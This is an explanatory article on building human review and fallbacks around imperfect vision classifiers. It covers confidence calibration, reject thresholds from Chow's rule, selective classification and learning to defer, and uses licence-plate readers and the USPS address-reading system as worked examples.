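# Error-tolerant use of imperfect vision systems: how fallbacks and human review limit the cost of recognition mistakes

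## What does it mean to plan for a vision system's mistakes?

Computer vision programs extract information from images. They read number plates and postal addresses, and mark suspicious areas on X-rays. None of them is right every time. Error-tolerant use means organizing the work so that most of a program's mistakes are caught before they affect anyone, or so that those that get through do little harm.

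The idea comes from engineering for human error. In *Evidence-Based Error Analysis*, a paper on cockpit equipment, Hooey, Aurisicchio and colleagues (2014) describe an error-tolerant system as one that guards against errors where possible and helps people detect and recover from the rest. They list five ways to deal with an error: eliminate it, make it rarer, make it easier to detect, make it easier to recover from, or reduce its consequences. Only the first two concern accuracy. They also point out that a test run without errors shows only that the conditions of that test produced none. They were writing about pilots, but the point also applies to cameras, since a license plate reader that made no mistakes on a dry afternoon in June may still misread plates on a wet night in December.

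Suppose a driver whose plate is BOK 4172 has paid for parking and pulls up at the exit. The camera misreads the plate as BDK 4172, the computer finds no payment under that plate, and the barrier stays shut. The driver presses a button, and an attendant looks at the car and lets it out after a two-minute delay. If the same camera and software were in a police car, and BDK 4172 were the plate of a stolen vehicle whose last known driver had a gun, the same misreading could lead to an armed stop of someone who has done nothing wrong.

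Confusing D and O is an ordinary mistake. The plate-reading software in *Efficient License Plate Recognition via Pseudo-Labeled Supervision with Grounding DINO and YOLOv8* (2025) confused pairs such as D and O, I and 1, and J and U, which the paper attributes to small or similar lettering.

### Scores and thresholds

The main program in such a system is a classifier, which assigns an input, here an image, to one of a set of categories. A simple plate reader does this once per character, choosing among letters and digits. It also gives a confidence score, a number for how likely its answer is to be right. *ICPR 2026 Competition on Low-Resolution License Plate Recognition* (Laroca, Nascimento and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which every entry gave a plate text and a confidence score, such as 0.9876 or 0.4521, for each vehicle. The images were small and blurred, taken while the cars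 were still far from the camera. The winning team read 82.13% of the plates exactly right. The organisers note that recent systems do far better on sharp images.

A confidence score helps an operator only if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the system is right. About 90% of the answers scored 90% should be correct. Earlier studies had found image classifiers overconfident. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared three older designs with three recent ones and found that the recent ones are underconfident on familiar kinds of image, where they are right more often than their scores suggest. For one recent model, a simple adjustment of the scores cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 9.4 percentage points to 1.6. On badly corrupted images, however, some adjusted models had less reliable scores than the same models without the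 adjustment. An operator who adjusts the scores in good light therefore can't assume that a score of 90% will still mean 90% accuracy in fog.

Scores also need to differ between right answers and wrong ones, or nobody can use them to find the wrong ones. In the plate contest the winner's average score on correct readings was only 6.67 points above its average on incorrect readings. The team in seventeenth place read fewer plates correctly, 77.30%, but its gap was 22.80 points. For a car park with an attendant on hand, the seventeenth-placed software might be the better buy. (A gap between averages is a crude guide, since scores squeezed into a narrow range can still put most of the errors at the bottom.)

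The operator turns a score into an action by picking a threshold, the score at which the system switches from one action to another. Google's teaching page *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* gives the example of a spam filter that scores one email 0.99 for spam and another 0.51. Both go to the spam folder if the threshold is 0.5, but only the first does if it is 0.95.

At the car-park exit the thing sought is a car that has not paid. A false alarm is a case the system flags although the thing sought is absent, such as the paid-up driver stuck at the barrier. A miss is a case the system passes although the thing sought is present, such as a non-payer who drives out. Suppose the system holds a car when it finds no payment for the plate and the score of the reading reaches the threshold, and otherwise opens the barrier. Over 1,000 exits, 20 of them by non-payers, the (invented) results might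 look like this:

| Threshold for holding a car | Paid drivers stuck (false alarms) | Non-payers who get out (misses) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 12 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 6 | 3 |
| 0.95 | 2 | 7 |

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. Reducing both would take a better camera or a better classifier. Google warns against defaulting to 0.5 when one kind of mistake is more serious than the other, or when the thing sought is rare. Here it is present in 2% of all cases, a share called the base rate. The right threshold depends on how serious each kind of mistake is, and the classifier has no information about that.

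A vision system's accuracy doesn't determine how much harm it will do. A licence plate reader that gets one plate in a hundred wrong makes ten mistakes per thousand cars, whether it is used in a car park or on a police patrol. In the car park, if all ten mistakes leave a driver who has paid stuck at the barrier, they take up twenty minutes of an attendant's day. On patrol, most of the ten would match no wanted vehicle and go unnoticed, but one that did match could lead officers to draw their guns. *Designing automation for human use* (2010), a paper on how far to automate a task, accordingly counts the risks that follow from decisions and actions as a criterion alongside reliability.

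### Three ways to divide the work

Most systems that put a person and a classifier on the same task use one of three arrangements, or a mixture of them.

Under the first, the machine decides the easy cases and passes the doubtful ones on without answering, which engineers call rejection. Muric and Minton (2026) use two thresholds for this in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*. Let *p* be the calibrated probability that a car has not paid. The barrier opens if *p* is below the lower threshold and stays shut if *p* is at or above the upper one. In between, an attendant checks the car. Each car the machine lets out adds *p* to the expected number of misses, so a hundred cars released at *p* = 0.02 will include about two non-payers. Each car it holds adds 1 − *p* to the expected number of false alarms. Cars in the middle band add nothing to either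 count because Muric and Minton generously assume that the reviewer is never wrong, so any savings calculated this way are a best case.

The arrangement also misses mistakes that the system makes with high confidence. If the incorrect reading BDK 4172 has a score of 0.97, it falls outside the doubtful band and no attendant sees it. At the exit this hardly matters, because the driver is there and will complain.

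In the second arrangement, the machine flags cases and a person confirms them. For example, a police plate reader can raise an alert, and an officer then compares the photograph with the text before acting. An officer who looks carefully will see the O. This takes little human effort because people check only the cases the machine flags, but it also means they never find the ones it misses. The person also starts from the machine's answer, which can lead to automation bias, the tendency to accept that answer even when the evidence in front of them contradicts it.

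In the third, the machine and a person judge separately, neither seeing the other's answer, and someone settles the disagreements. This would be impractical in a car park, where an attendant would have to write down every plate, but it makes more sense where a single miss could do serious harm. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, found it in use alongside triage, and they caution that replacing a second human reader with software may just move the work to whoever arbitrates. Mistakes go uncaught when the machine and the person both make the same one, because there is no disagreement to settle.

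*How to Enable Effective Cooperation Between Humans and NLP Models* (Huang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) divides cooperation with language software in a similar way. Its "triage-based" cooperation matches the first arrangement, and its "sequential" kind, in which one party proposes and the other decides, covers the second. The last kind differs a little from separate judgement with a referee, because it merges the two opinions into one result.

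### Four kinds of fallback

Each arrangement needs a fallback, meaning whatever handles a case when the machine's answer is missing, doubtful or wrong. The obvious fallback is human review, in which a person checks the image or the machine's answer before anyone acts on it. Human reviewers cope with situations that no designer foresaw, such as a plate hidden behind a bicycle rack, but they are slow and make mistakes too. Thimbleby, Oladimeji and Cairns (2015), in *Unreliable numbers*, report from laboratory work that people key in about 3.5% of numbers wrong without noticing. An attendant who types plates in by hand to correct the camera will sometimes replace one wrong plate with another.

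A second independent reading can do part of the job without a person. If two readers each get one plate in twenty wrong, and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on only one plate in 400. When they disagree, the system can reject the case. But independence is hard to achieve. If a screw head makes the O look like a D, a second camera beside the first will probably make the same mistake. The plate contest results suggest that even partly independent readings are useful. The third-placed team ran four models on five images of each car and took a character-by-character vote over the twenty results. Laroca and colleagues consider effective use of the five images the most consistent feature of the strongest entries.

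A consistency check compares the answer with something already known. The older Brazilian plates in the contest have three letters followed by four digits, and the fifth-placed team's software allowed only letters in the first three places. That rule stops an I there from being read as a 1, but it can't catch BOK 4172 being misread as BDK 4172, since O and D are both letters. The car park has better data to check against, its own list of cars inside. BOK 4172 came in at nine and has not left, and no BDK 4172 ever came in. The police could check the vehicle itself. If the stolen vehicle is a red van and the camera is looking at a blue hatchback, the match is probably false. Some numbers include a checksum, an extra digit calculated from the others, so that most misreadings produce a mismatch.

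The remaining fallback is to reverse the mistake afterwards, by refund, appeal or redelivery. Suppose the car park has no barrier and bills drivers by post. The owner of BDK 4172 gets a bill for a car park they have never visited, writes in, and the company cancels it. Reversal costs the operator little because it deals only with people who complain, but for the same reason, an owner who pays without reading the bill never gets the money back.

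### What makes an error tolerable

The central principle, according to Thimbleby and colleagues, is that an error need not do harm, beyond the effects of the delay, if someone notices and repairs it fast enough. The danger is escaped errors, which get past every check and affect someone. Planning for a possible mistake therefore starts with asking whether anyone would notice it. A driver who has paid knows the barrier should open, and can press a button if it stays shut. But if the camera misreads a non-payer's plate as that of someone who has paid, nothing at the exit reveals the mistake. The car park can tolerate this only because it loses a few pounds each time.

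Someone also has to notice the mistake in time. An officer who compares the photograph with the plate before stopping the car prevents the harm. Making the comparison two minutes later, when the driver is already out of the car with hands raised, does little more than shorten the stop. How much timing matters depends on whether the error can be undone. A barrier can be raised again and a company can refund a parking charge, but no procedure can undo an injury or a bad fright. Only checks made before anyone acts can prevent that kind of harm.

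The number of errors also matters, though it is easy to overlook when a system is small. One attendant can easily handle ten stuck drivers a day at two minutes each. At a toll plaza with 20,000 cars a day, the same rate means 200 stuck drivers and nearly seven hours of work. If the images were as poor as those in the plate contest, where even the winner failed on 17.87%, the plaza would have some 3,600 misreads a day and need about 120 hours of attendants' time. Traffic would back up onto the motorway even though each error would be as easy to notice and correct as the one in the car park.

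An operator can estimate this load before choosing a threshold. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes a Scottish trial in which the software sent 12.4% of cases for an extra human review, and 63% of those reviews took thirty seconds or less. The vendor had supplied four thresholds, and either of the two more sensitive ones would have given the readers more to review.

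## When should the machine decline to decide?

An operator who can predict how many cases a threshold will send to people still has to decide whether that number is too high or too low. The standard method comes from C. K. Chow's work on machines that read print at Burroughs, an American maker of business machines. Chow set it out in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (1957) and returned to it in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Printed characters wear and smudge, and the reading devices added noise, so some readings were bound to be doubtful. Chow treated each reading as a decision under uncertainty. The designer assigns a cost to every outcome, then looks for the rule with the lowest average cost. Designers who couldn't name the costs could instead fix the share of characters the machine may reject and minimize errors within that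 limit.

### Weighing a mistake against a check

Suppose a machine has read the address on an envelope. Let *p* be the chance that the reading is wrong, which for a calibrated system is one minus the confidence score. A wrong answer costs *L*, and a person's check costs *c*. Accepting the reading costs *p* × *L* on average. Sending it to a person costs *c*, if for the moment that person never makes a mistake. The check is the cheaper choice whenever

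*p* × *L* > *c*, which is the same as *p* > *c* / *L*.

Under Chow's rule, the machine should decline to decide when a check costs less than the expected cost of an error. An operator needs only the ratio of the cost of a check to the cost of an error, which is often easier to guess than either cost alone. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a check that costs a fifth as much as an error. The machine should then answer only if it is more than 80% sure. Whether it is 88% or 96% sure makes no difference, so the probabilities have to be accurate only around the threshold. When there are two possible answers, the likelier one is always at least 50% likely to be right, so a check that costs more than half as much as an error is never worthwhile.

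The rule in this form gives every mistake the same penalty, but missing a disease is usually worse than raising a false alarm. Tortorella (2000), in *An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers*, derived a separate threshold for each kind of error and tested the pair on the medical records of 768 women, 268 of whom had diabetes. Referring a case for another test always carried a penalty of 12.5 units. When the penalty was 50 units for a missed case and 25 for a false alarm, referral was never worthwhile. At 100 and 50, it was worthwhile only for scores between 0.20 and 0.25. At 400 and 200, the band ran from 0.10 to 0.90, and the classifier referred more than half of the test cases. The test set was small, so the exact limits mean little, but the band widened quickly as the penalties for mistakes rose.

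### What each extra rejection buys

Operators who can't estimate *L* can still plot the error rate among accepted answers against the share of cases rejected. *Design, Integration, and Evaluation of Form-Based Handprint and OCR Systems* (Wilson, Geist and colleagues, 1996) describes how to do this for optical character recognition (OCR), the reading of text by machine. The operator runs the system on a sample with known answers, sorts the results by confidence, removes them starting with the least confident, and records the error rate of those left at each stage. If the line is flat, the confidence scores are worthless, because rejecting cases at random would work just as well.

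Geist and Wilkinson (1992), in *OCR Error Rate Versus Rejection Rate for Isolated Handprint Characters*, compared such curves for programs from more than twenty-five organisations. All had read the same 58,646 handwritten digits in a test run by NIST, the American standards agency. IBM's program misread about 3.5% of them. With perfect scores it could have rejected exactly those 3.5% and had no errors left. The curve that Geist and Wilkinson fitted to its results works out as follows:

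| Digits rejected so far | Error rate among accepted digits | Chance that the next digit rejected is really misread |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.5% | 64% |
| 5% | 1.5% | 24% |
| 10% | 0.7% | 9% |
| 15% | 0.4% | 4% |

Most of the digits the program rejected first were ones it had misread. By the time it had rejected a tenth of the digits, it was sending people about ten correct readings for every wrong one. Nearly all the programs followed this pattern, although they used different methods and the worst made over five times as many errors as the best. Digit readers have improved a great deal since then, but an operator should expect similar diminishing returns from any system whose scores are informative but imperfect.

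The last column shows where to stop rejecting cases. Under Chow's rule, the operator stops when the next case's probability of being wrong falls to *c* / *L*, because beyond that point checks cost more than the errors they prevent.

Chow's 1970 paper also showed that the error rate can be calculated from the rejections. Dalitz (2009), in *Reject Options and Confidence Measures for kNN Classifiers*, gives the relation as

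*e*(*t*) = ∫₀ᵗ *r*(*s*) d*s* − *t* × *r*(*t*),

where *t* is the highest risk of error that the system accepts, *r*(*t*) the share of cases it then rejects, and *e*(*t*) the wrong answers it accepts as a share of all cases. The reasoning is simpler than the formula. Suppose that raising the accepted risk from 10% to 12% lets through another 5,000 envelopes. Each had a chance of between 10% and 12% of being wrong, so about 550 of them are. Adding up such steps from zero gives the total number of errors, and nobody has to know a single correct address. The calculation is only as good as the probabilities, however.

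### A reviewer who makes mistakes

People misread addresses too. If the reviewer is wrong with probability *h*, sending the case to review costs *c* for the reviewer's time plus *h* × *L* for the reviewer's mistakes. Review is now worthwhile when *p* × *L* > *c* + *h* × *L*, or

*p* > *c* / *L* + *h*.

Here is an example with invented figures. A sorting office handles 1,000,000 envelopes. The machine accepts its own reading on 900,000 of them and gets 1% of those wrong. It sends the other 100,000 to people, who get 2% wrong, compared with the 30% the machine would have got wrong alone. Each review costs $0.04 and each misdelivery $0.50, and the machine's running costs are small enough to ignore.

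| Arrangement | Misdeliveries | Reviews | Cost at $0.50 per misdelivery | Cost at $500 per misdelivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine only | 39,000 | 0 | $19,500 | $19,500,000 |
| Machine with review | 11,000 | 100,000 | $9,500 | $5,504,000 |
| People only | 20,000 | 1,000,000 | $50,000 | $10,040,000 |

At $0.50 per misdelivery, the mixed arrangement costs half as much as the machine alone and less than a fifth as much as people alone. Misdeliveries account for $5,500 of its cost and reviews for $4,000. The threshold is 0.04 / 0.50 + 0.02, or 10%, so the machine should send a person any envelope it is more than 10% likely to misread. If its scores behaved like those of IBM's digit reader, it would reach that threshold after rejecting a little under a tenth of the mail.

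If the envelopes contain passports and a misdelivery costs $500, the review fee adds only 0.04 / 500, or 0.008%, to the threshold. The threshold falls to 2.008%, which is practically the reviewer's own error rate. Many of the 900,000 envelopes that the machine used to accept have a risk between 2% and 10%, and these should now go to a person.

Even when mistakes are this expensive, an office does better not to send every envelope to people. The machine is right more often than they are on the easy envelopes, so replacing its answers with theirs would add errors. This is why the people-only arrangement costs $4.5 million more than the mixed one, even at the old threshold. An office that wants fewer errors than people or the machine would make alone has to combine their readings, for example by sending disagreements to a third reader.

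### Two checks that fail together

The example gives the reviewers a single error rate. What an operator needs is their error rate on the cases that the machine got wrong. Call it *m*, the chance that the reviewer misses a mistake given that the machine has made one. Then

escaped errors = wrong answers accepted + (wrong answers sent to review × *m*).

This counts only the machine's mistakes, but the total should also include the correct readings that reviewers change to wrong ones. If the sorting office's reviewers are wrong 2% of the time on every kind of envelope, they miss 600 of the machine's 30,000 mistakes and wrongly change 1,400 of its 70,000 correct readings, which gives the 2,000 errors assumed above.

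Suppose, though, that the office measured the 2% on ordinary mail. The machine tends to fail on envelopes with bad handwriting or smeared ink, and reviewers miss 20% of its mistakes on those. They then let 6,000 mistakes through instead of the expected 600. With the spoiled readings and the 9,000 errors that never reached review, misdeliveries rise to 16,400 and the bill to $12,200. Review is still better than the machine alone, but it helps much less than the office had budgeted for. If the envelopes held passports, the 5,400 unexpected errors would cost $2.7 million.

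Two checks that share a cause of error are wrong together more often than independent checks would be. Suppose a machine and a person each misread 5% of envelopes. If their mistakes were independent, both would misread 0.25% of the mail. But suppose 90% of the envelopes are clean and each reader gets 1% of those wrong, while 10% are smudged and each gets 41% of those wrong. Each reader's overall error rate is still 5%, but both are now wrong on 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41² of the mail, or 1.69%, nearly seven times as much. When the machine is wrong, the person is also wrong about 34% of the time, even though neither influences the other. A reviewer who can see the machine's answer may do worse still, because of automation bias.

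Wilson and colleagues report that most of the more accurate programs in the NIST tests made highly correlated mistakes. A second good program would therefore have caught fewer of the first one's errors than its accuracy suggested. One likely cause is that some handwritten characters are ambiguous to any reader.

People and machines shared fewer mistakes. Geist read 10,000 of the digits himself under the same conditions as the programs. He marked 1.22% as ambiguous and misread 0.35% of the rest, while the best program, allowed to reject as many, made over four times as many errors. This is one man's performance on clean single digits, but it shows that a person could read many of the images that the machines of 1992 failed to read. As machines improve, a growing share of their mistakes may be on images that nobody can read, and a reviewer looking at the same image will then help less. Giving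 the reviewer information the machine didn't have would help more. For instance, if the machine saw only the postcode, a person who can also see the name of the town can use it to catch a wrong digit.

### Fixing the error rate instead of the costs

Sometimes nobody can put a sensible price on a mistake. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of pricing the moment when an autopilot hands control back to the driver. They use selective classification, an approach that Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener set out in 2010. It describes a system by its coverage, the share of cases it answers, and its risk, the error rate among those answers. The machine in the sorting office has a coverage of 90% and a risk of 1%. The operator chooses a maximum risk, and the aim is to answer as many cases as possible without exceeding it.

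Geifman and El-Yaniv's method starts with a trained image classifier and a set of labelled images that were not used to train it. It sorts the images by confidence score, tries a threshold in the middle, and counts the errors above it. Since a low count might be luck, it calculates how high the true error rate could plausibly be. If that figure is below the target, the method lowers the threshold so that the classifier answers more cases. Otherwise, it raises the threshold. It repeats these steps, and thirteen rounds are enough for 5,000 images.

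"Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks" describes a method that keeps a classifier's error rate below a chosen target by letting it decline some images. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object, the classifier was wrong 6.46% of the time when it had to answer everything. With a target of 1%, it answered 78.6% of new images and got 0.92% of those wrong. With a target of 2%, it answered 84.7%. On ImageNet, which has a thousand categories, the method could guarantee an error rate of 2% while answering almost 60% of the images, counting an answer as right if the correct category was among the classifier's top five guesses. The guarantee held with a probability of 99.9%, provided that new images came from the same source as those used to calibrate the method.

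Declining a fifth of the images to reduce the error rate from 6.46% to 1% is wasteful. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) measures this waste against an ideal system that accepts all of its correct answers before any wrong one. If the classifier's overall accuracy is *a* and its coverage is *c* (which no longer stands for a cost), the ideal accuracy is 100% when *c* is at most *a*, and *a* / *c* when *c* is larger. With ideal ordering, the CIFAR-10 classifier could have reached a 1% error rate by declining only 5.5% of the images. It declined about four times as many because some of its wrong answers had higher confidence than some of its correct ones.

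Rabanser and Papernot trace the gap to five sources: inherently ambiguous images, a classifier too simple for the task, scores in the wrong order, too little test data, and practical problems such as imperfect training or a change in the images. The order of the scores is probably the most useful of these for someone choosing equipment, because it can be improved without improving the answers. In their tests, averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks narrowed the gap more than any other method. However, they count every error as equally bad, which an operator can't do when some envelopes contain passports and others contain advertising.

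### Learning which cases suit the person

Chow's rule with a single *h* sends people the cases on which the machine is least sure, which may not be the cases where people help most. Suppose the machine has a 40% chance of misreading a badly faded address and the reviewer has a 38% chance. If each misdelivery costs $0.50, a review prevents one cent's worth of errors on average but costs four cents. On an address in joined-up handwriting, the machine's risk is 15% and the reviewer's is 1%, so a review prevents seven cents' worth of errors for the same four cents. The office should therefore send the handwritten address to the reviewer and let the machine read the faded one, even though the machine is much less sure of it.

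Learning-to-defer methods find such a rule from data. David Madras and colleagues proposed the idea in *Predict Responsibly* (2017), aiming for fairness as well as accuracy. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), Mozannar and Sontag train a classifier together with a rejector, which decides whether the classifier or the expert should answer. The training data includes the expert's past decisions, so the rejector can learn which cases that expert handles well.

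The number of combined errors is a poor training target because a small change to the program usually leaves it unchanged. Mozannar and Sontag replace the count with a smoother function and prove that this function is consistent. This means roughly that, with enough data and a flexible enough program, minimizing the function also gives the best combination of machine and person.

The method needs records of the expert's decisions, which many offices don't keep, and what it learns about one reviewer may not hold for the next. Recent work covers teams. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) deals with choosing among several experts. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) deals with experts who change over time, which is closer to how a sorting office with three shifts and a holiday rota works.

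### Confident mistakes

All of these rules depend on *p*, which the machine estimates itself. Suppose it reports 95% confidence for each envelope in a batch but reads only 80% of them correctly. The office's threshold is a 10% risk, so the machine accepts them all. Each envelope then costs an expected ten cents in misdeliveries, whereas a review would have cost five cents, including the reviewer's own mistakes. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* argues that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off once the estimated probabilities contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each class, so an office could require more confidence for a 7 than for a 4.

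Recalibrating the scores helps with one part of this problem. Chow's rule requires calibrated scores, but an operator who always sends the least confident tenth of the mail to review needs only the scores to be in the right order. Most calibration methods change the scores without reordering them, so a wrong reading that scored higher than a right one will usually still do so. Rabanser and Papernot tested temperature scaling, a common method that divides a network's raw outputs by a constant. It greatly improved calibration but left the gap from the ideal system almost unchanged.

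Wilson and colleagues choose the threshold from the measured error curve, so they don't need true probabilities. The sample used to measure the curve must resemble the real work and be separate from the training data, on which the system looks better than it is. They blame unrepresentative samples for systems that passed their trials but then made more errors, or rejected more cases, than expected in use. Their procedure includes repeating the measurement periodically.

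Unfamiliar inputs are harder to deal with than ambiguous ones. Chow's rule is meant for ambiguity, such as a digit that could be a 1 or a 7. Dalitz distinguishes this from an input that belongs to none of the known classes, such as half of a broken letter. A classifier whose probabilities must add up to one has to divide that total among the letters it knows, and it may give nearly all of it to one letter. Adding an "unknown" class doesn't solve the problem, because no set of examples can represent everything the machine has never seen. Dalitz instead measures how far an input lies from the nearest training examples and rejects it if the distance is unusually large. On two historic prints, this method found broken and touching characters well but was less reliable at recognising specks and stains.

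Changes in the images can also affect the whole range of scores, as Hekler and colleagues found with badly corrupted images. Rabanser and Papernot tested selective classifiers on photographs with increasing artificial damage and on tissue slides from a hospital that had supplied no training data. As the images became less like the training data, accuracy fell further below the ideal at the same coverage, and the classifiers became confidently wrong. Rabanser and Papernot recommend adding a separate check for changed conditions.

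Suppose a large customer of the sorting office switches to a new envelope design, and the machine misreads 6,000 of the customer's 10,000 envelopes, giving every one a confidence of 97%. None goes to review, so even perfect reviewers would make no difference, because *m* applies only to mistakes that reach them. Their queue is no longer than usual and their error rate is the same as last week, so nothing the office normally watches would reveal the problem before complaints arrived. To find it sooner, the office would have to check some of the mail that the machine rated with high confidence.

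### When reviewers run out of hours

A price of four cents per review holds only if the office can always add reviewers. At ten seconds each, 100,000 reviews take about 278 hours, which is an eight-hour shift for 35 people. If rain smears the ink and the machine rejects 200,000 envelopes, the office needs another 35 people and can't hire them by the afternoon.

Some systems reject so many cases that passing them to people hardly works, even in good conditions. In a second NIST test, which Wilson and colleagues also describe, programs read whole handwritten answers about jobs and industries from the 1990 US census and got between 40% and 80% of them wrong. The best program brought its error rate down to 6.3%, but only by rejecting half of the answers. Wilson and colleagues say that a system has no economic value if people must check everything. They advise operators to compare the cost of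 typing in everything with the combined cost of the machine and typing in the rejected cases.

When reviewers' time is short, the operator should give it to the cases where review prevents the most loss. If a misdelivery costs $0.50, reviewing an envelope with a 30% risk saves an average of ten cents after all costs, while reviewing one with a 12% risk saves one cent. An office that can do only some of its reviews should therefore drop those nearest the threshold, since skipping them loses little. If the envelopes contain passports, skipping the one with a 12% risk costs about $50 on average, so it would be better to hold the mail until the next day. If some cases take much longer than others, the operator should rank them by savings per minute of review.

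Researchers on learning to defer have begun to include workload limits in training. *Probabilistic Learning to Defer* (2025), cited in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026), presents a method that aims to control how the work is distributed while also considering who is likely to be right.

The office could also ask its reviewers to work faster, but Wilson and colleagues note that people tire quickly when they read at their maximum rate. If hurrying raises the reviewers' error rate from 2% to 5%, the threshold at $0.50 per misdelivery rises from 10% to 13%, and envelopes with a risk between those figures are no longer worth sending to them. For the passports, the threshold rises from about 2% to about 5%, and a hurried reviewer is more likely than the machine to cause a misdelivery on an envelope with a 4% risk.

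## How did machines that often failed come to read mail, cheques and old books?

In the 1990s, the US Postal Service (USPS) used machines that read fewer than half of the addresses on the mail they handled, according to *The Postal Service’s digital detectives are marking a milestone*, a USPS article from April 2024. The machines were still worth having because a letter that one of them couldn't read went to a slower machine and then, if necessary, to a person.

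### One letter's route

Fast optical readers at mail-sorting plants came first. Hackaday, a technology website, describes a version that could read 42,000 addresses an hour by 1970. It swept a beam of light across the envelope to find the right line of the address, measured the height of the letters, and then scanned them more finely to identify them by their strokes and curves. Handwriting varied too much for the machine to read.

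From 1995, when the optical reader could not read the address on a letter, a second system called the Remote Computer Reader tried to read it from a picture. Brian Tanton of Lockheed Martin, which supplied the second system, explains the procedure in Mailing Systems Technology, a trade magazine. The sorter sprayed the letter with a fluorescent barcode that identified the envelope, and the letter went into a tray while its picture went to the Remote Computer Reader. About half an hour later the letter passed through a sorter again, which read the barcode and looked up the address that the computer had found. A machine that sorts several letters a second has almost no time to process each address, but the computer could take longer over the picture while the letter sat in its tray.

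If the second reader failed too, the picture went to a remote encoding centre, where a worker called a keyer typed in the missing parts of the address. Keyers enter the ZIP code (the American postcode) first, then the city and state, then the street. The centre's computers compare the entry with a list of known addresses, and once it matches one, the plant can spray on the barcode that later machines use to sort the letter. The list also catches some of the keyers' mistakes. If a keyer types 41 for 14 and the street has only twenty houses, nothing matches, but on a longer street the mistake would go through.

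The keyers cannot work out some addresses either, such as an envelope a child has addressed to "Grandma". The Postal Record (2022), the magazine of the letter carriers' union, describes an envelope addressed to a yellow house across from the gas station and next to the drugstore. It had a ZIP code, so the keyer sent it to the local post office, hoping someone there would know the house. Without a ZIP code, it would have gone back to the plant as a dead letter.

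When a machine misreads an address, it doesn't flag the letter, which may then go to the wrong house. But the written address is still on the envelope, so the carrier may notice the mismatch, or the people at the wrong house can put the letter back in the post. It then arrives a few days late.

### From 55 centres to one

In 1995 the second reader read only 2% of handwritten addresses and 35% of printed ones. Tanton reports that it read 23% of handwritten addresses after a software upgrade in 1997, 52% by 1998, and 89% about ten years after the start, when it also read 94% of printed ones. These are a supplier's figures, and some of the improvement may reflect easier mail, because the computer at first received only letters that another machine had rejected but later read everything from the collection boxes.

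A reader that fails on 98% of handwritten addresses sounds useless. But each address it did read saved a keyer some work, and each one it rejected needed no more keying than before. Even a weak reader can pay for itself on these terms, as long as it rarely accepts a wrong answer and costs little to run. USPS also gave its suppliers a reason to improve the software by promising them a share of the savings. (A contract like that needs a limit on errors, since a supplier could otherwise raise the read rate just by lowering the threshold.)

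The effect is visible in the keyers' workload, which fell sharply after the 1990s. The first encoding centre opened in Salt Lake City in 1994, and within three years there were 55. The Salt Lake Tribune's *The first and last of its kind, a Salt Lake City* (2016) gives yearly totals of 19 billion images for 1997 and 2 billion for 2015. The table converts these to daily averages. Its figures for 2021 and 2022 come from The Postal Record, and its 2024 figure comes from USPS.

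| Year | Encoding centres | Images sent to keyers per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 55 | 52 million |
| 2015 | 1 | 5.5 million |
| 2021 | 1 | 4.7 million |
| 2022 | 1 | 3 million |
| 2024 | 1 | 2.3 million |

Better software explains only part of the fall, since people also send far fewer handwritten letters than in the 1990s. By 2024 the machines could read about 99% of addresses.

Keyers do the remaining work quickly, each averaging 879 images an hour in 2022, or one every 4.1 seconds. USPS's *On the Job*, a staff profile, gives a typing rate of about 7,150 keystrokes an hour, or roughly eight per image. At 879 images an hour, 2.3 million images a day take about 2,600 hours of keying, or some 330 eight-hour shifts. The centre tests its keyers on speed and accuracy twice a week.

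As the machines took the easier mail, however, the keyers were left with images that took longer to decipher, Barbara Batin, the centre's manager, told The Postal Record. Closing the other 54 centres also removed the spare capacity. Batin called the remaining centre "a single point of failure" for the whole country. It has three internet connections, which enter the building at different points, according to Hackaday. During one Christmas rush, many keyers worked twelve hours a day, six days a week, for almost a month.

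Canada Post sent representatives to see the system but decided not to copy it. According to Batin, it chose instead to require customers to print their addresses. This prevents some recognition errors, but it moves the work to everyone who sends a letter.

### How much a machine must reject

A postal reader can check its answer against a list of real addresses. NIST also tested how well programs read single characters with less help. In *The First Census Optical Character Recognition System Conference* (1992), Wilkinson, Geist and colleagues report that about half of the programs in the first test correctly read more than 95% of digits, 90% of capitals and 80% of lower-case letters.

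The program with the fewest errors, from OCR Systems, misread about 1.6% of the digits when it had to answer every time. But its confidence scores barely helped identify those errors. Rejecting a tenth of the digits lowered its error rate only to about 1.5%, according to the curve that Geist and Wilkinson fitted to its results. Rejecting the same share lowered the error rate of IBM's program from 3.5% to 0.7%. IBM's program was therefore the better choice for an operator with many people to key in the rejected digits, while OCR Systems' was better for one with no reviewers.

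Whole forms were harder than single digits, because the software also had to cut each number into characters. Garris and Wilson (1992), in *Reject Mechanisms for Massively Parallel Neural Network Character Recognition Systems*, ran NIST's own system on 2,100 handwritten forms with room for 273,000 digits. They raised the rejection threshold in steps:

| Digits rejected | Error rate among the rest |
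|---|---|
| 0% | 5.9% |
| 10% | 2.2% |
| 20% | 1.3% |
| 32% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 98% | 0.4% |

Rejecting the first tenth of the digits removed more than half of the errors. Reaching an error rate of 1% required rejecting almost a third of the digits, and rejecting half lowered the rate by only another 0.2 points. Even among the 2% of digits with the highest scores, about one in 230 was wrong.

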